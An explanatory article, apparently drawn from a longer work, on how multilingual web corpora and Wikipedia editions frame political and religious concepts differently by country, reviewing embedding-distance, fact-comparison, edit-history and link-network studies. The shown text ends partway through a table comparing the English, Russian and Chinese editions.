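# National Framings of Politics and Religion in Multilingual Training Data, and Whether Language Models Inherit Them

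## How text from many countries reaches a language model

A national framing is a way of describing a concept that is typical of one country's texts. It includes the facts writers choose, the links they draw to other subjects and the value they attach to the concept. Political and religious concepts have national framings more often than scientific ones do, because countries disagree much more about censorship or martyrdom than about hydrogen. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text written by people in many countries, sometimes in more than a thousand languages. Researchers have been asking whether a model inherits these framings, describing a concept in one country's way because its training data contained that framing.

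For example, Russian writers traditionally credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italian writers credit Guglielmo Marconi. Both can give the same facts, including Popov's demonstration of a receiver in 1895 and Marconi's patent application in 1896, and still disagree about which event counts as the invention.

A coverage gap is a simpler difference, in which one language's source has a fact or an article that another's lacks. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) looked for articles on 150 concepts in 20 of Wikipedia's language editions and found usable ones for 149 concepts in English and 106 in Swahili. The Swahili edition lacks more articles because fewer people write it, so the gap is not evidence of how Swahili speakers see the concepts.

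Coverage gaps and framing can overlap in practice. InfoGap, a method that Samir and colleagues published in 2024, compares biographies fact by fact across Wikipedia's language editions. According to Chen, they found large coverage gaps among biographies of LGBT people in English, French and Russian, and the Russian edition included a disproportionate number of facts with negative connotations. Each missing fact is a coverage gap, but when the gaps consistently favor one view of the subject, they also amount to a framing.

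### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, the training corpus, from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Formally, pretraining minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the corpus.

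That sum does not measure truth or fairness. If most Russian texts on the invention of radio name Popov, a model predicts Russian text best by giving Popov a high probability. A sentence that appears a thousand times also affects the parameters far more than one that appears once, so the proportions of a corpus can affect which framings a model inherits.

In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with chosen examples of good answers and feedback on the answers it produces. This stage uses much less text than pretraining, but it lets developers decide how the model should handle topics such as abortion or a disputed border. A publicly funded Swiss consortium has published its methods for training Apertus, a family of models. *Apertus* (2025) reports pretraining on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, followed by post-training that included a step to align answers on controversial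 topics with constitutional values. Roughly 40 percent of the pretraining text was in languages other than English, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which introduces the successor models.

Most commercial developers do not fully disclose their corpus or post-training data, so outsiders who study a deployed model generally have to infer what it was trained on from its answers.

### The web corpora

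The best-known public source of pretraining text is Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Raw crawls are full of duplicates, menus and spam, so developers usually train on filtered versions.

Multilingual work relies on several such sets. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) merges and cleans two older collections. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) draws on 96 crawls from 2013 to April 2024 and leaves out English because an earlier set, FineWeb, already covered it. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) is the largest and combines pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

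English accounts for 42 percent of Common Crawl's pages but only 18 percent of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). Common Crawl also regards English as over-represented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

| Corpus | Size | Languages | Share of English | Figures from |
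|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | 6.3 trillion tokens | 167 | under half | Nguyen and colleagues |
| FineWeb2 | 5 billion documents, 20 terabytes | 1,868 pairs of language and script | none | Penedo and colleagues |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 together | about 22 trillion tokens | as above, plus English | 78% of tokens | Oepen and colleagues |
| HPLT 3.0 | about 30 trillion tokens | nearly 200 | 55% of tokens | Oepen and colleagues |

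Only about 40 percent of the documents that Penedo and colleagues started from passed the test for English, so the 78 percent does not reflect the proportions of the web itself. Part of the difference probably comes from how duplicates were removed. FineWeb's makers removed repeats only within each crawl, so an English page that survives in ten crawls can count ten times. For the other languages, FineWeb2's makers removed repeats across all the crawls at once. HPLT 3.0 has the same asymmetry, except that Russian and Chinese are handled like English. The repeats still count towards influence, because a model trained on them learns from them.

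The amount of text falls steeply from the largest languages to the smaller ones. HPLT 3.0 has about 24 times as many tokens in English as in Spanish, and about 5,000 times as many as in Basque. Developers can compensate by sampling small languages more often, so a corpus's proportions are only a rough guide to what a given model learned from.

Many small languages also depend on very few kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70 percent of their language-script pairs, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which biblical pages alone made up more than half. What a model learns about religion in these languages starts from Christian scripture, whatever their speakers believe. Large languages have a much wider mix of text, in which news reports and sales copy are prominent.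 *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media account for a fraction of one percent of English pages.

### Wikipedia, Wikidata and DBpedia

Wikipedia is small compared with a web crawl, but it has an outsized role in training data. It has more than 300 language editions, and volunteers write each one largely independently of the others. The Turkish article on a subject such as pilgrimage is usually not a translation of the Korean one, and the two have different editors and sources.

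That independence has limits. Johnson and Lescak of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, point out in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that many smaller editions let editors start an article from a machine translation, often of the English version. They attribute the remaining differences to local context and to each community's rules and software. All editions share a neutral point of view policy, but they differ greatly in which sources they consider reliable, and this affects which points of view an article can express at all.

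Two knowledge graphs, DBpedia and Wikidata, developed alongside Wikipedia. A knowledge graph stores facts as things and the relations between them, such as "Marie Curie – place of birth – Warsaw". DBpedia's software extracts these facts from each language edition of Wikipedia separately, chiefly from the summary boxes at the side of articles, so a disagreement between two editions can carry over into DBpedia. Wikidata, by contrast, is a single store that volunteers maintain for all languages. Every item in it has a number, and each Wikipedia edition links its articles to those numbers.

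Wikidata's item numbers make it possible to match articles across languages. Searching by name is less reliable. When Chen tried it, the search matched *Sin* to Singapore and *Sun* to Sun Microsystems. Wikidata's language coverage is also uneven. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined 6.5 million entries on people and found that all had a name label in English, 41.5 percent had one in Chinese and 5.1 percent had one in Swahili.

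Models use these sources in three ways, the first of which is as training data. Johnson and Lescak judged that many large language models, perhaps all, had used Wikipedia text extensively. Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for the original BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018.

Wikipedia also serves as a standard for quality. For CulturaX, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small statistical language model on each language's Wikipedia and used it to compute the perplexity of every web page in that language. Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text badly, so a high score means the page is unlike Wikipedia. They then dropped roughly the highest-scoring tenth of pages. FineWeb2 used Wikipedia less directly, to set the thresholds for some of its filters. These filters check features such as the proportion of lines that end in punctuation, and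 FineWeb2 set each threshold at the point where the filter would discard a tenth of that language's Wikipedia.

Filters of this kind select text by style, but they could still reduce the share of some viewpoints if the people who hold them tend to write in forums or sermons rather than in encyclopedic prose. Neither team tested for this, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation tasks do not measure bias or diversity.

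The remaining use is lookup, which lets many chatbots fetch pages or facts when a question comes in and add them to the model's input. Kronk cites an analysis of over 5,000 prompts in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited or paraphrased Wikipedia in 58 percent of definitional and factual queries. That figure may include both lookup and what the models had learned in training. A framing that comes from lookup is not inherited from training data, and it would disappear if the system fetched a different page.

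### Embeddings, cosine distance and LLM judges

Researchers can compare thousands of articles in more languages than any one person reads by converting the text into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or an article. It is produced by a model called an encoder, which is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Chen used an encoder that produces 768 numbers per sentence, then averaged the lists for the sentences in each article's opening section into one list.

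One can picture each list as an arrow in space. Cosine distance measures how far two arrows differ in direction, whatever their lengths:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. With two numbers per text, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1 and u · v is 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles.

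A large distance between two articles shows that they differ, but not how they differ or which takes the more favourable view. Encoders also handle some language pairs better than others, so two neutral articles on a chemical element, one in Hindi and one in Chinese, may be far apart only because the encoder matches those languages badly. Encoders are also trained on the same kind of material they are used to compare. The largest part of the training data for the encoders in *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) was FineWeb2, and multilingual Wikipedia was among the additions.

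To assess content, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares the answers of other models. They write an instruction, such as "score from 1 to 5 how favourably this answer describes the government", attach an answer and collect the score. They can repeat this for many thousands of answers. Developers also use LLM judges. *Apertus 1.5*, for example, reports training a model to follow a written charter and publishes the prompts for the judge.

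The judge model also learned from web text, much of it English, so it may treat the most common framing as neutral. Studies that checked their judge against human raters in each language therefore deserve more weight.

### Why a language is not a country

Nearly all of this material is sorted by language, but the framings studied here are national. Johnson and Lescak describe a range of Wikipedia editions, from those such as English, French and Arabic, which have editors from many countries, to Japanese and Croatian, which depend much more on a single country. An "Arabic view" of a political concept may therefore average together views from Morocco, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, whose governments and newspapers often disagree.

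Chinese Wikipedia is the case that most often misleads, because a study that uses it to represent China would mostly measure the views of people outside the mainland. The Chinese government has blocked the Chinese edition in mainland China since 2015 and every other edition since 2019. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese-speaking communities abroad write much of the Chinese edition, along with some mainland editors who get around the block. A web crawl can also include Chinese pages from mainland sites, so one model may learn quite different accounts of Taiwan's status in the same language.

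Web corpora keep some trace of geography. In HPLT 3.0, the most common national domain among a language's pages is usually that of the country where people speak it (.cz for Czech, for example), most clearly for mid-sized European languages. Closely related languages are harder to separate. Fluent speakers who inspected samples for Oepen and colleagues found that the Bosnian portion was mostly Serbian text. A model that learned "Bosnian" from it could pick up Serbian accounts of the wars of the 1990s, and a test in Bosnian would then mislead researchers about where those accounts came from.

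Translation further weakens the link between a text's language and its country of origin. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers 4.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text in 36 languages, all machine-translated from 155 million English documents, so its Finnish text may contain nothing written by a Finn.

### What a model might do with the framings

The evidence has to distinguish between three possibilities. The first is that models keep each language's framing. Pretraining gives some reason to expect this, since the words of a Russian question make typical Russian continuations more probable. Models would then give language-conditioned answers, whose content changes with the language of the question, and the Russian answer would resemble Russian sources. Guey and colleagues (2026), whom Chen cites, found that a model asked who invented the radio named Popov in Russian and Marconi in English and Italian.

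Alternatively, models may merge the framings into one dominant view, because they use the same parameters for every language and can apply what they learn in one language to another. Since English makes up half the corpus or more, that view would most likely come from English-language sources, and a question in Swahili or Polish would get much the same answer as one in English.

Or post-training may override both. A model's answers would then follow its developer's rules, and two models trained on similar text would answer differently wherever their developers' rules differed.

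These possibilities are hard to tell apart because a model that gives the same answer in every language could have merged the national framings in its training data, or could equally have learned a uniform answer in post-training. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare the same model before and after post-training, or run an experiment that changes the corpus and holds everything else fixed. The outcome may also vary by subject. For example, a model might lose national framings of elections if its developer wrote many rules about them, but keep those of religious ritual if the developer wrote none.

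## Comparing how Wikipedia's language editions describe the same concept

Researchers mainly compare Wikipedia's language editions by measuring the distance between embeddings of their articles or by checking which facts each article contains. With both methods, they have found differences that look like national framings, although neither method measures framing on its own.

### Calibrated distance

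Chen used embeddings to compare how 20 Wikipedia language editions describe 150 concepts. Of these, 120 are split evenly among four domains: religion (sin, pilgrimage), politics (democracy, censorship), science and technology (DNA, the internet) and popular culture (anime, fast food). The other 30 are neutral concepts that should mean much the same everywhere, such as hydrogen, the number three, the colour red, dogs and water. Chen used Wikidata item numbers to match each concept to its articles. Of the 3,000 possible articles, 154 did not exist and 47 were too short to use, which left 2,799.

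Chen compared only the opening section of each article, because openings vary less in length and layout than whole articles. The LaBSE encoder turned each opening into an embedding. The cosine distance between two of these embeddings is the raw distance between two editions' accounts of a concept.

Raw distances also depend on how well the encoder matches each pair of languages. For the neutral concepts, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Reimers and Gurevych found in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) that LaBSE favours certain pairs of languages. When they mixed several language combinations in one test, it ranked sentence pairs by similarity slightly less accurately.

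Chen therefore subtracts the average for the neutral concepts in the same two languages:

calibrated distance(c, i, j) = d(c, i, j) − b(i, j)

Here d(c, i, j) is the raw distance between the articles on concept c in languages i and j. The baseline b(i, j) is the average raw distance between the neutral articles in those languages.

Suppose two articles on pilgrimage have a raw distance of 0.30. If they are in Persian and Indonesian, the calibrated distance is 0.30 − 0.107 = 0.193, so those editions differ much more on pilgrimage than on neutral subjects. If they are in Hindi and Chinese, the calibrated distance is 0.30 − 0.389 = −0.089, so those editions differ less on pilgrimage than on neutral subjects.

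To check the baselines, Chen ran the same encoder on 1,012 sentences that professionals had translated into all 20 languages. Since the content is the same, most of the remaining distance between languages must come from the encoder. Language pairs that were far apart on neutral Wikipedia articles were usually far apart on these sentences too, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This supports using a separate baseline for each pair.

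However, the average distance was much smaller for the translations (0.062) than for the neutral articles (0.215). Independent authors choose different details and wording even for a neutral topic like hydrogen. A positive calibrated distance therefore means that articles differ more than independently written ones usually do.

### Which concepts and languages diverge

Chen repeated the analysis with two other encoders, multilingual MPNet and CMLM. The table gives the average calibrated distance for each domain. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant after correction for testing four domains.

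| Domain | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034* | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026* | −0.042* |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041* |
| Science and technology | −0.024* | −0.032* | −0.063* |

To test significance, Chen pooled a domain's 30 concepts with the 30 neutral ones, shuffled the labels 10,000 times and recalculated the result, including the baselines, each time. With LaBSE, a difference as large as the one for religion rarely arose by chance (p = 0.007).

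All three encoders rank religion first and science last, but only LaBSE scores religion clearly above the baseline. The other two also reverse LaBSE's order of politics and popular culture. Chen suggests that training may explain part of the difference, since LaBSE learned only by matching translations, from 6 billion sentence pairs, while CMLM learned mostly from text in one language at a time. I think the comparison between religion and science is well supported, but whether editions differ more about religion than about dogs and hydrogen depends on the encoder.

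The concept-level rankings are more consistent across encoders, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.79 between LaBSE and the other two. Under LaBSE, the concepts that diverge most are sacrifice (+0.115), censorship (+0.108), clergy (+0.093) and martyr (+0.085). The most closely aligned are virus (−0.074), evolution (−0.072), and democracy and bacteria (both −0.068).

Politics averages near zero because its concepts fall on both sides of the baseline. Censorship and refugee (+0.057) are well above it, while democracy and civil rights (−0.064) are well below it. Chen also lists human rights among the most aligned concepts, but its score of −0.007 is close to the baseline.

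The editions may agree so closely about democracy, even though governments constantly dispute it, because an article's opening mostly defines the term. Editors can share a definition while disagreeing about which countries meet it. Those disagreements would appear later in the article or in articles about particular countries, and Chen's data include neither.

Chen also ranked the languages by their average distance from the other 19 on religious concepts. Korean and Polish (both +0.056), Persian (+0.055) and Turkish (+0.052) were the most divergent, and Japanese (−0.010) and Chinese (+0.001) were the least. The Chinese figure mostly reflects editors outside mainland China, where the government blocks Wikipedia. English ranked sixth (+0.044), so it is not a midpoint among the editions on religion.

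The lower end of this ranking is more stable than the upper end. When Chen resampled the concepts 5,000 times, Japanese was among the four least divergent languages in every sample, and Chinese was among them in 96 percent. Turkish stayed among the four most divergent in only 59 percent.

### What the distances leave open

Chen did not compare the distances with human ratings, so it is unclear whether a bilingual reader would notice or care about a difference of 0.115. Two articles can also be far apart without disagreeing. The opening of one article on temples might focus on Buddhist buildings and the opening of another on Hindu ones, and the editors of each might accept every sentence in the other.

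Articles that share a Wikidata number may not cover quite the same subject. Chen assumed that they do but did not verify it. This matters particularly for religion, because a language's usual word for "clergy" or "sacrifice" may belong to one tradition. Some of the measured divergence could then come from differences in vocabulary.

Copying between editions would instead make them look more alike. Chen checked 889 articles for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool had produced them, and flagged 13 percent overall and 42 percent of those in Swahili. Removing the flagged articles barely changed the result for religion, from +0.034 to +0.032.

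Encoders may also have national associations of their own. Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, placed the names of 40 European countries in sentences such as "They come from Romania" and translated the sentences into 12 other languages. For both LaBSE and multilingual MPNet, the direction in which the embeddings varied most separated Eastern from Western Europe in all 13 languages. It also correlated with the countries' GDP (0.48 for LaBSE and 0.79 for MPNet).

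This could distort a comparison of articles. If two openings on censorship make the same point, but one uses a German example and the other a Romanian one, they might end up further apart than if the examples were German and French. Calibration would probably not correct for this, because articles on hydrogen or dogs have little to do with particular countries. But Libovický tested only short template sentences, so the size of the effect in a full paragraph is unknown.

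A model's associations can also depend on the languages it learned from. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small language models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individual versus collective. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language shifted the English concepts more, on average, than changing the random seed. These models predict text and are not encoders like LaBSE, and the shifts do not necessarily match the views of people who speak the added language. But the result makes it harder to assume that any encoder is a neutral measuring instrument.

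### Comparing articles fact by fact

Checking individual facts avoids some of these problems. In *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages*, Samir, Park and colleagues (2024) applied their InfoGap method to the English, French and Russian biographies of about 2,700 people. Half were LGBT people, and the rest resembled them in most social characteristics other than sexual orientation.

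InfoGap first uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to split each paragraph into short statements, such as "Griner was born on October 18, 1990". It then embeds the statements with LaBSE and finds the two closest matches for each in the other edition's article, searching only paragraphs that resemble the original one. A correction lowers the rank of generic statements that resemble almost everything. Finally, InfoGap gives GPT-4 the candidates in context to determine whether the other article conveys the same information.

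InfoGap uses embeddings only to suggest candidate matches, so an encoder's weaknesses affect the results less than they do in a direct measurement of distance. The researchers checked 80 facts by hand for each pair of languages. InfoGap's F1 score, which combines missed matches and false matches on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.78 and 0.90. Running GPT-4 on every biography would have been expensive, so the researchers trained smaller models on GPT-4's decisions and used those for the full set.

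Biographies of the same person differed substantially between editions. In the median case, the French article contained 35 percent of the facts in the English one, and the Russian article contained 23 percent. The English article contained 55 percent of the facts in the French one and 66 percent of those in the Russian one. Editions also contained more about their own nationals. For Russian people, the English article contained only 44 percent of the facts in the Russian one, and for French people, it contained only 29 percent of the facts in the French one.

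Most of this is a coverage gap. To look for framing, Samir and colleagues labelled each sentence as portraying the person positively, negatively or neutrally.

Their figures support a narrower claim than the conclusion mentioned earlier about negative facts in the Russian edition. About 51 percent of the negative facts in Russian biographies of LGBT people also appeared in the English versions, compared with 39 percent for other people. These percentages measure how much negative material the two editions share, which could be high simply because English editors included the same material.

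A more direct test is whether Russian articles about LGBT people are especially likely to include the negative facts found in the English ones. These articles did include more of the English facts in general, but the effect was not clearly stronger for negative facts. Negative material was also rare in the Russian biographies, at 1.4 percent compared with 7.7 percent in English.

The evidence on omitted positive facts is stronger. In 274 biographies of LGBT people, the Russian article left out positive facts from the English one at a significantly higher rate than neutral facts. The reverse was true in 105. For French, the figures were 236 and 199. The counts are not fully comparable because English articles usually contain more facts, which makes an imbalance easier to detect.

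For example, the English article on Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, omitted his call for employees to donate to Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, which the Russian article described. The English article on Chelsea Manning, who leaked US military documents, omitted a politician's praise for her that the French article included. Either difference could reflect a national framing or one editor's interest in the subject.

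Some factual differences are unrelated to national views. In *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese edition listed the death rate for climbers on K2 as 29.5 percent, while the Italian edition listed it as 26.5 percent. Editions also differed by a metre on the height of Everest because one had an outdated figure. A method that counts mismatched facts would count these differences as well as a dispute over who won a war.

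### Whether editions converge over time

Chen and Samir et al. each examined articles at a single point in time, but Wikipedia changes constantly. In *Converging "Truths"?*, Kummer and Steffen (2025) followed articles on about 100 historic battles through two decades of edits, concentrating on 14 editions. For example, until 2007 the German article on Aspern-Essling, an 1809 battle between Napoleon's army and Austria, reported an Austrian victory, while the French article reported a French one. The French article now describes an Austrian victory without strategic consequences, and the gap between the two editions' figures for French casualties has fallen from 9,000 to 500.

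To measure the trend across all the battles, the researchers averaged the embeddings of every edition's 2020 article on a battle, then calculated how far each earlier version was from that average. The distance fell by 10 to 12 percent after an article gained links to other language editions or a standard summary box. They attribute this to links and boxes making contradictions easier for editors to notice.

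This explanation is uncertain because editors choose when to add a link or a box, and they may do so while improving the whole article. Using 2020 as the reference point adds to the uncertainty, because a two-line article that grows into a full account will probably move closer to the average of mature articles even if nobody has settled a disagreement. The researchers plan to use articles on planets and chemical elements as a comparison group, which should help to separate the effect of articles growing from the effect of editors resolving disagreements.

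*Converging “Truths”?* reports that disagreements over casualty figures shrank after editors linked the articles, but disagreements over troop strength grew at first and began to narrow only after five or six quarters.

In *Convergence of Truth Through Language Links in Historical Data*, a master's thesis that Kummer supervised, Haag found no convergence. Haag compared yearly figures for 40 battles in six editions, using English as the reference. The average difference from English ranged from 23 percent for Spanish to 33 percent for French. The difference stayed roughly level for German, Italian and Portuguese but grew significantly for French and Spanish. Haag interprets this as a sign that editors take a figure from one source and rarely return to it. The sample is small, and the AI model that extracted the figures made some errors. Still, the two studies together suggest that the general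 account of a battle converges more readily than the disputed numbers.

Convergence may not produce a neutral account either. Kummer and Steffen found that battle articles in the winners' languages appeared about two years earlier than those in the languages of uninvolved countries, and were longer and closer to the multilingual average. Other editions may therefore be moving towards the winner's version. All of the battles took place before the First World War, and editors may be much less willing to compromise about a living politician or a current border.

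### When a small group controls an edition

Editions can correct one another only if their editors are free to make changes. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition, introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes the edition's article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known denialists' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates.

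Croatian users had been pointing out such problems since at least 2013, but the Wikimedia Foundation began to act only in 2020, according to Undark's *Wikipedia Has a Language Problem. Here's How to Fix It* (2021). By then, volunteers had done much of the work of removing the administrators. The foundation published an assessment in 2021 that called the episode "project capture". The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, quoted the assessment's finding that the failure of the shared complaints process pointed to a significant weakness in governance across all Wikimedia projects.

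The assessment partly blamed the decision to have separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions for closely related varieties of one language. Kharazian and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete because the Serbian edition faced similar threats and largely escaped capture. They interviewed 15 people, mostly editors and administrators, to find out why.

Both editions were attractive targets for takeover because they had large audiences and readers who responded to national narratives. But the Serbian edition spread power among its editors early. One of its founders recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint administrators. Another editor described an even split between liberals and right-wingers, which made it hard for either side to take over.

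In the Croatian edition, one person was for a time almost the only active editor who could appoint administrators. The ruling group relied more on personal loyalty than on formal rules and made decisions in private chats. These accounts come from a few people recalling past events, so they are not enough to establish which difference was decisive.

Editions can also differ sharply without being captured. Kharazian and colleagues cite a 2013 comparison of articles on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed Bosniaks in 1995. The Dutch article focused on the "fall" of the town and the English one on the "massacre", while the Croatian and Bosnian articles described a genocide. An early Serbian version played down the killings, and its editors then disputed the text.

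A small group can capture a language edition, so its articles may not represent a country's views. The Croatian edition has averaged only 181 active editors a month since 2016, and several Croatian historians said publicly that they did not consider it reliable. Its article on Jasenovac reflected the views of the people who controlled the edition, views that many Croatians rejected. An embedding comparison would probably have shown that the article was unusual, but not that a few administrators were responsible.

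Correcting an article does not remove earlier copies from training data. FineWeb2, for example, draws on web crawls going back to 2013, so it may still contain Croatian Wikipedia pages from the years when a nationalist group controlled that edition. A model trained on them could learn an account of Jasenovac that Wikipedia's editors have since rejected.

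## Ideology and religion in Wikipedia's link networks and in Wikidata

Framing can also show in which articles Wikipedia editors link to and which facts Wikidata volunteers record about a person or place. Researchers have searched these links and recorded facts for signs of ideology and religion. They have mostly found differences in coverage, with one country's subjects having more articles, links or recorded facts than another's. The clearest evidence of framing is in the names Wikidata uses for peoples and cultures.

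### An opinion model for linked articles

*Confrontation of capitalism and socialism in Wikipedia networks* (Ermann and Shepelyansky, 2024) treats six language editions of Wikipedia as networks, with articles as nodes and links as arrows between them. The copies date from 2017 and contain about 5.4 million articles in English and between 1.3 and 2 million in each of the other languages. The paper fixes the article on socialism at +1 (red) and the article on capitalism at −1 (blue). Every other article starts at 0 (undecided).

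The model then visits the other articles in random order. For each article i, it adds up the values of the articles that link to it:

Zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ σⱼ

Here σⱼ is the current value of article j, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if j links to i and 0 otherwise. Article i becomes +1 if Zᵢ is positive, becomes −1 if Zᵢ is negative, and keeps its value if Zᵢ is zero. After 20 passes, almost no articles still change. The polarization of the network is μ = 2f − 1, where f is the share of decided articles that are red, so μ runs from −1 (all blue) to +1 (all red). The order of visits affects the outcome, so the researchers averaged 1,000 runs.

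Suppose a tiny encyclopedia has six articles: Socialism, Capitalism, Trade union, Strike, Bank and Factory. The last four all link to one another. Socialism also links to Trade union and Strike, while Capitalism links only to Bank. One run might go like this:

- Trade union comes first. Only Socialism counts so far, so Z = +1 and the article turns red.
- Factory has one red neighbour and two undecided ones, so Z = +1 and it turns red.
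- Strike receives +1 each from Socialism, Trade union and Factory, so Z = +3 and it turns red.
- Bank receives −1 from Capitalism but +3 from its neighbours, so Z = +2 and it turns red too.

If Bank comes first, it turns blue, and then Factory does too. At Trade union, the two together outweigh Socialism (+1 − 2 = −1), so Trade union turns blue, followed by Strike.

In all 24 possible orders, the four articles end up the same colour, which is red unless Bank comes before both Trade union and Strike. They therefore end up red in two runs out of three, and their average polarization is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 0.33. Red is more common only because Socialism has two outgoing links and Capitalism has one. The result would be the same if the Socialism article were a long criticism of socialism.

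The 2024 paper describes a slightly different rule, in which each article divides a single vote equally among the articles it links to. In July 2025 the researchers added an erratum saying that they had computed all their numerical results with the simpler rule above. The choice of rule can change the outcome. With divided votes, three-quarters of the runs in the six-article example would end with Bank blue and the other three articles red.

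### Socialism and capitalism in six editions

The researchers ran the model with socialism against capitalism, then with a second pair, fixing communism at +1 and imperialism at −1 as well.

| Edition | One pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.455 | 0.141 |
| German | 0.385 | 0.243 |
| Russian | −0.752 | 0.276 |
| Spanish | 0.389 | 0.697 |
| Italian | 0.717 | 0.849 |
| French | 0.986 | 0.986 |

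These averages come from the captions to the paper's charts, and the paper's text contradicts them. The text says that adding the second pair lowered the red share in every edition except Russian. According to the captions, the share fell only in English and German, stayed the same in French, and rose in the other three. The captions are probably more reliable because they give specific averages.

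Nearly every run ended with almost the whole network either red or blue, as in the six-article example. The English figure of 0.141 therefore means that red won roughly 57 percent of the runs and blue 43 percent, not that most articles lean slightly towards socialism. A modest advantage in links can produce a very high score, so the French 0.986 is less remarkable than it looks.

The averages also vary by chance. The researchers estimate this variation at about 0.05 for most editions in a set of 1,000 runs. That is enough to make the order of German and Russian uncertain, but far too small to explain the gap between English and French.

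The choice of fixed articles matters more. The same Russian network came out strongly capitalist with one pair of articles and mildly socialist with two pairs. Ermann and Shepelyansky attribute the first result to Russia's "wild capitalism" of the 1990s and the second to decades of Communist rule. Either explanation could be right, but the model cannot test them. The prominence of the fixed articles does not explain the results either. The researchers measured it with PageRank, the likelihood that someone following links at random arrives at a page, and found no clear correlation with the editions' polarization.

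The preference for socialism did not last in the English edition. Ermann, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2025), in *Opinion formation in Wikipedia Ising networks*, repeated the two-pair contest on the March 2025 version. The polarization was −0.023 with the simple rule and −0.109 with divided votes, both slightly in favour of capitalism. Editors had added about 1.5 million articles since 2017, so the change could easily have come from new subjects and links rather than from a change in political views.

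In a three-way contest on the same edition, nationalism received 47 percent, liberalism 32 percent and communism 22 percent. One could therefore describe English Wikipedia as mildly socialist, mildly capitalist or nationalist, depending on the year and the articles chosen.

When Ermann and colleagues let articles sometimes go against the majority, the all-or-nothing pattern survived small amounts of this randomness. With much more, the colours mixed and the red share settled near half.

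### Why a link is not an endorsement

The scores of individual articles reflect how articles link to each other. In the 2017 English edition, the most capitalist article was about Étienne Clavier, a French classical scholar. The only article linking to his was the one on capitalism, because of his early use of a French word for capitalists. The article on Li Yong, a chancellor in ninth-century China, also scored among the most capitalist. Ermann and Shepelyansky attribute his score to links between imperialism and articles on empires and emperors.

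They also report that the model correctly places political leaders, but this evidence is weak. With 1,000 runs, seven US presidents, including Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama, had the same score, 0.007 below the English average, which the researchers counted as a lean towards capitalism. With 100,000 runs, all seven were slightly above the average but still below Lenin and Stalin. The model therefore separates American from Soviet leaders, but it barely distinguishes Reagan from Obama, so it may be detecting only which country each article is connected to.

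The same problem affects the contest between Christianity (+1) and Islam (−1). The average was 0.509 in English and 0.142 in Russian, so Christianity won about 75 percent of the English runs and 57 percent of the Russian ones. Ermann and Shepelyansky point out that Muslims make up 10 to 12 percent of Russia's population, a much larger share than in the United States or Britain. If the Russian edition has more articles about Muslim regions and people, that could produce the difference even if no article describes Islam more favourably.

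In the English edition, India leaned furthest towards Islam, ahead of Pakistan and Bangladesh, and Nepal was fourth. Most people in India and Nepal are Hindus, but the contest did not include Hinduism, so the two countries' articles had to lean one way or the other.

### Trump, Putin and Xi in three editions

Ermann and colleagues also ran three-way contests on the English, Russian and Chinese editions of March 2025. Each article takes the colour that gets the most votes from the articles linking to it, with divided votes. The table gives the average share of articles each side won.

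| Edition | Trump | Putin | Xi | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 46% | 14% | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Russian | 19% | 78% | 3% | 4% | 93% | 3% |
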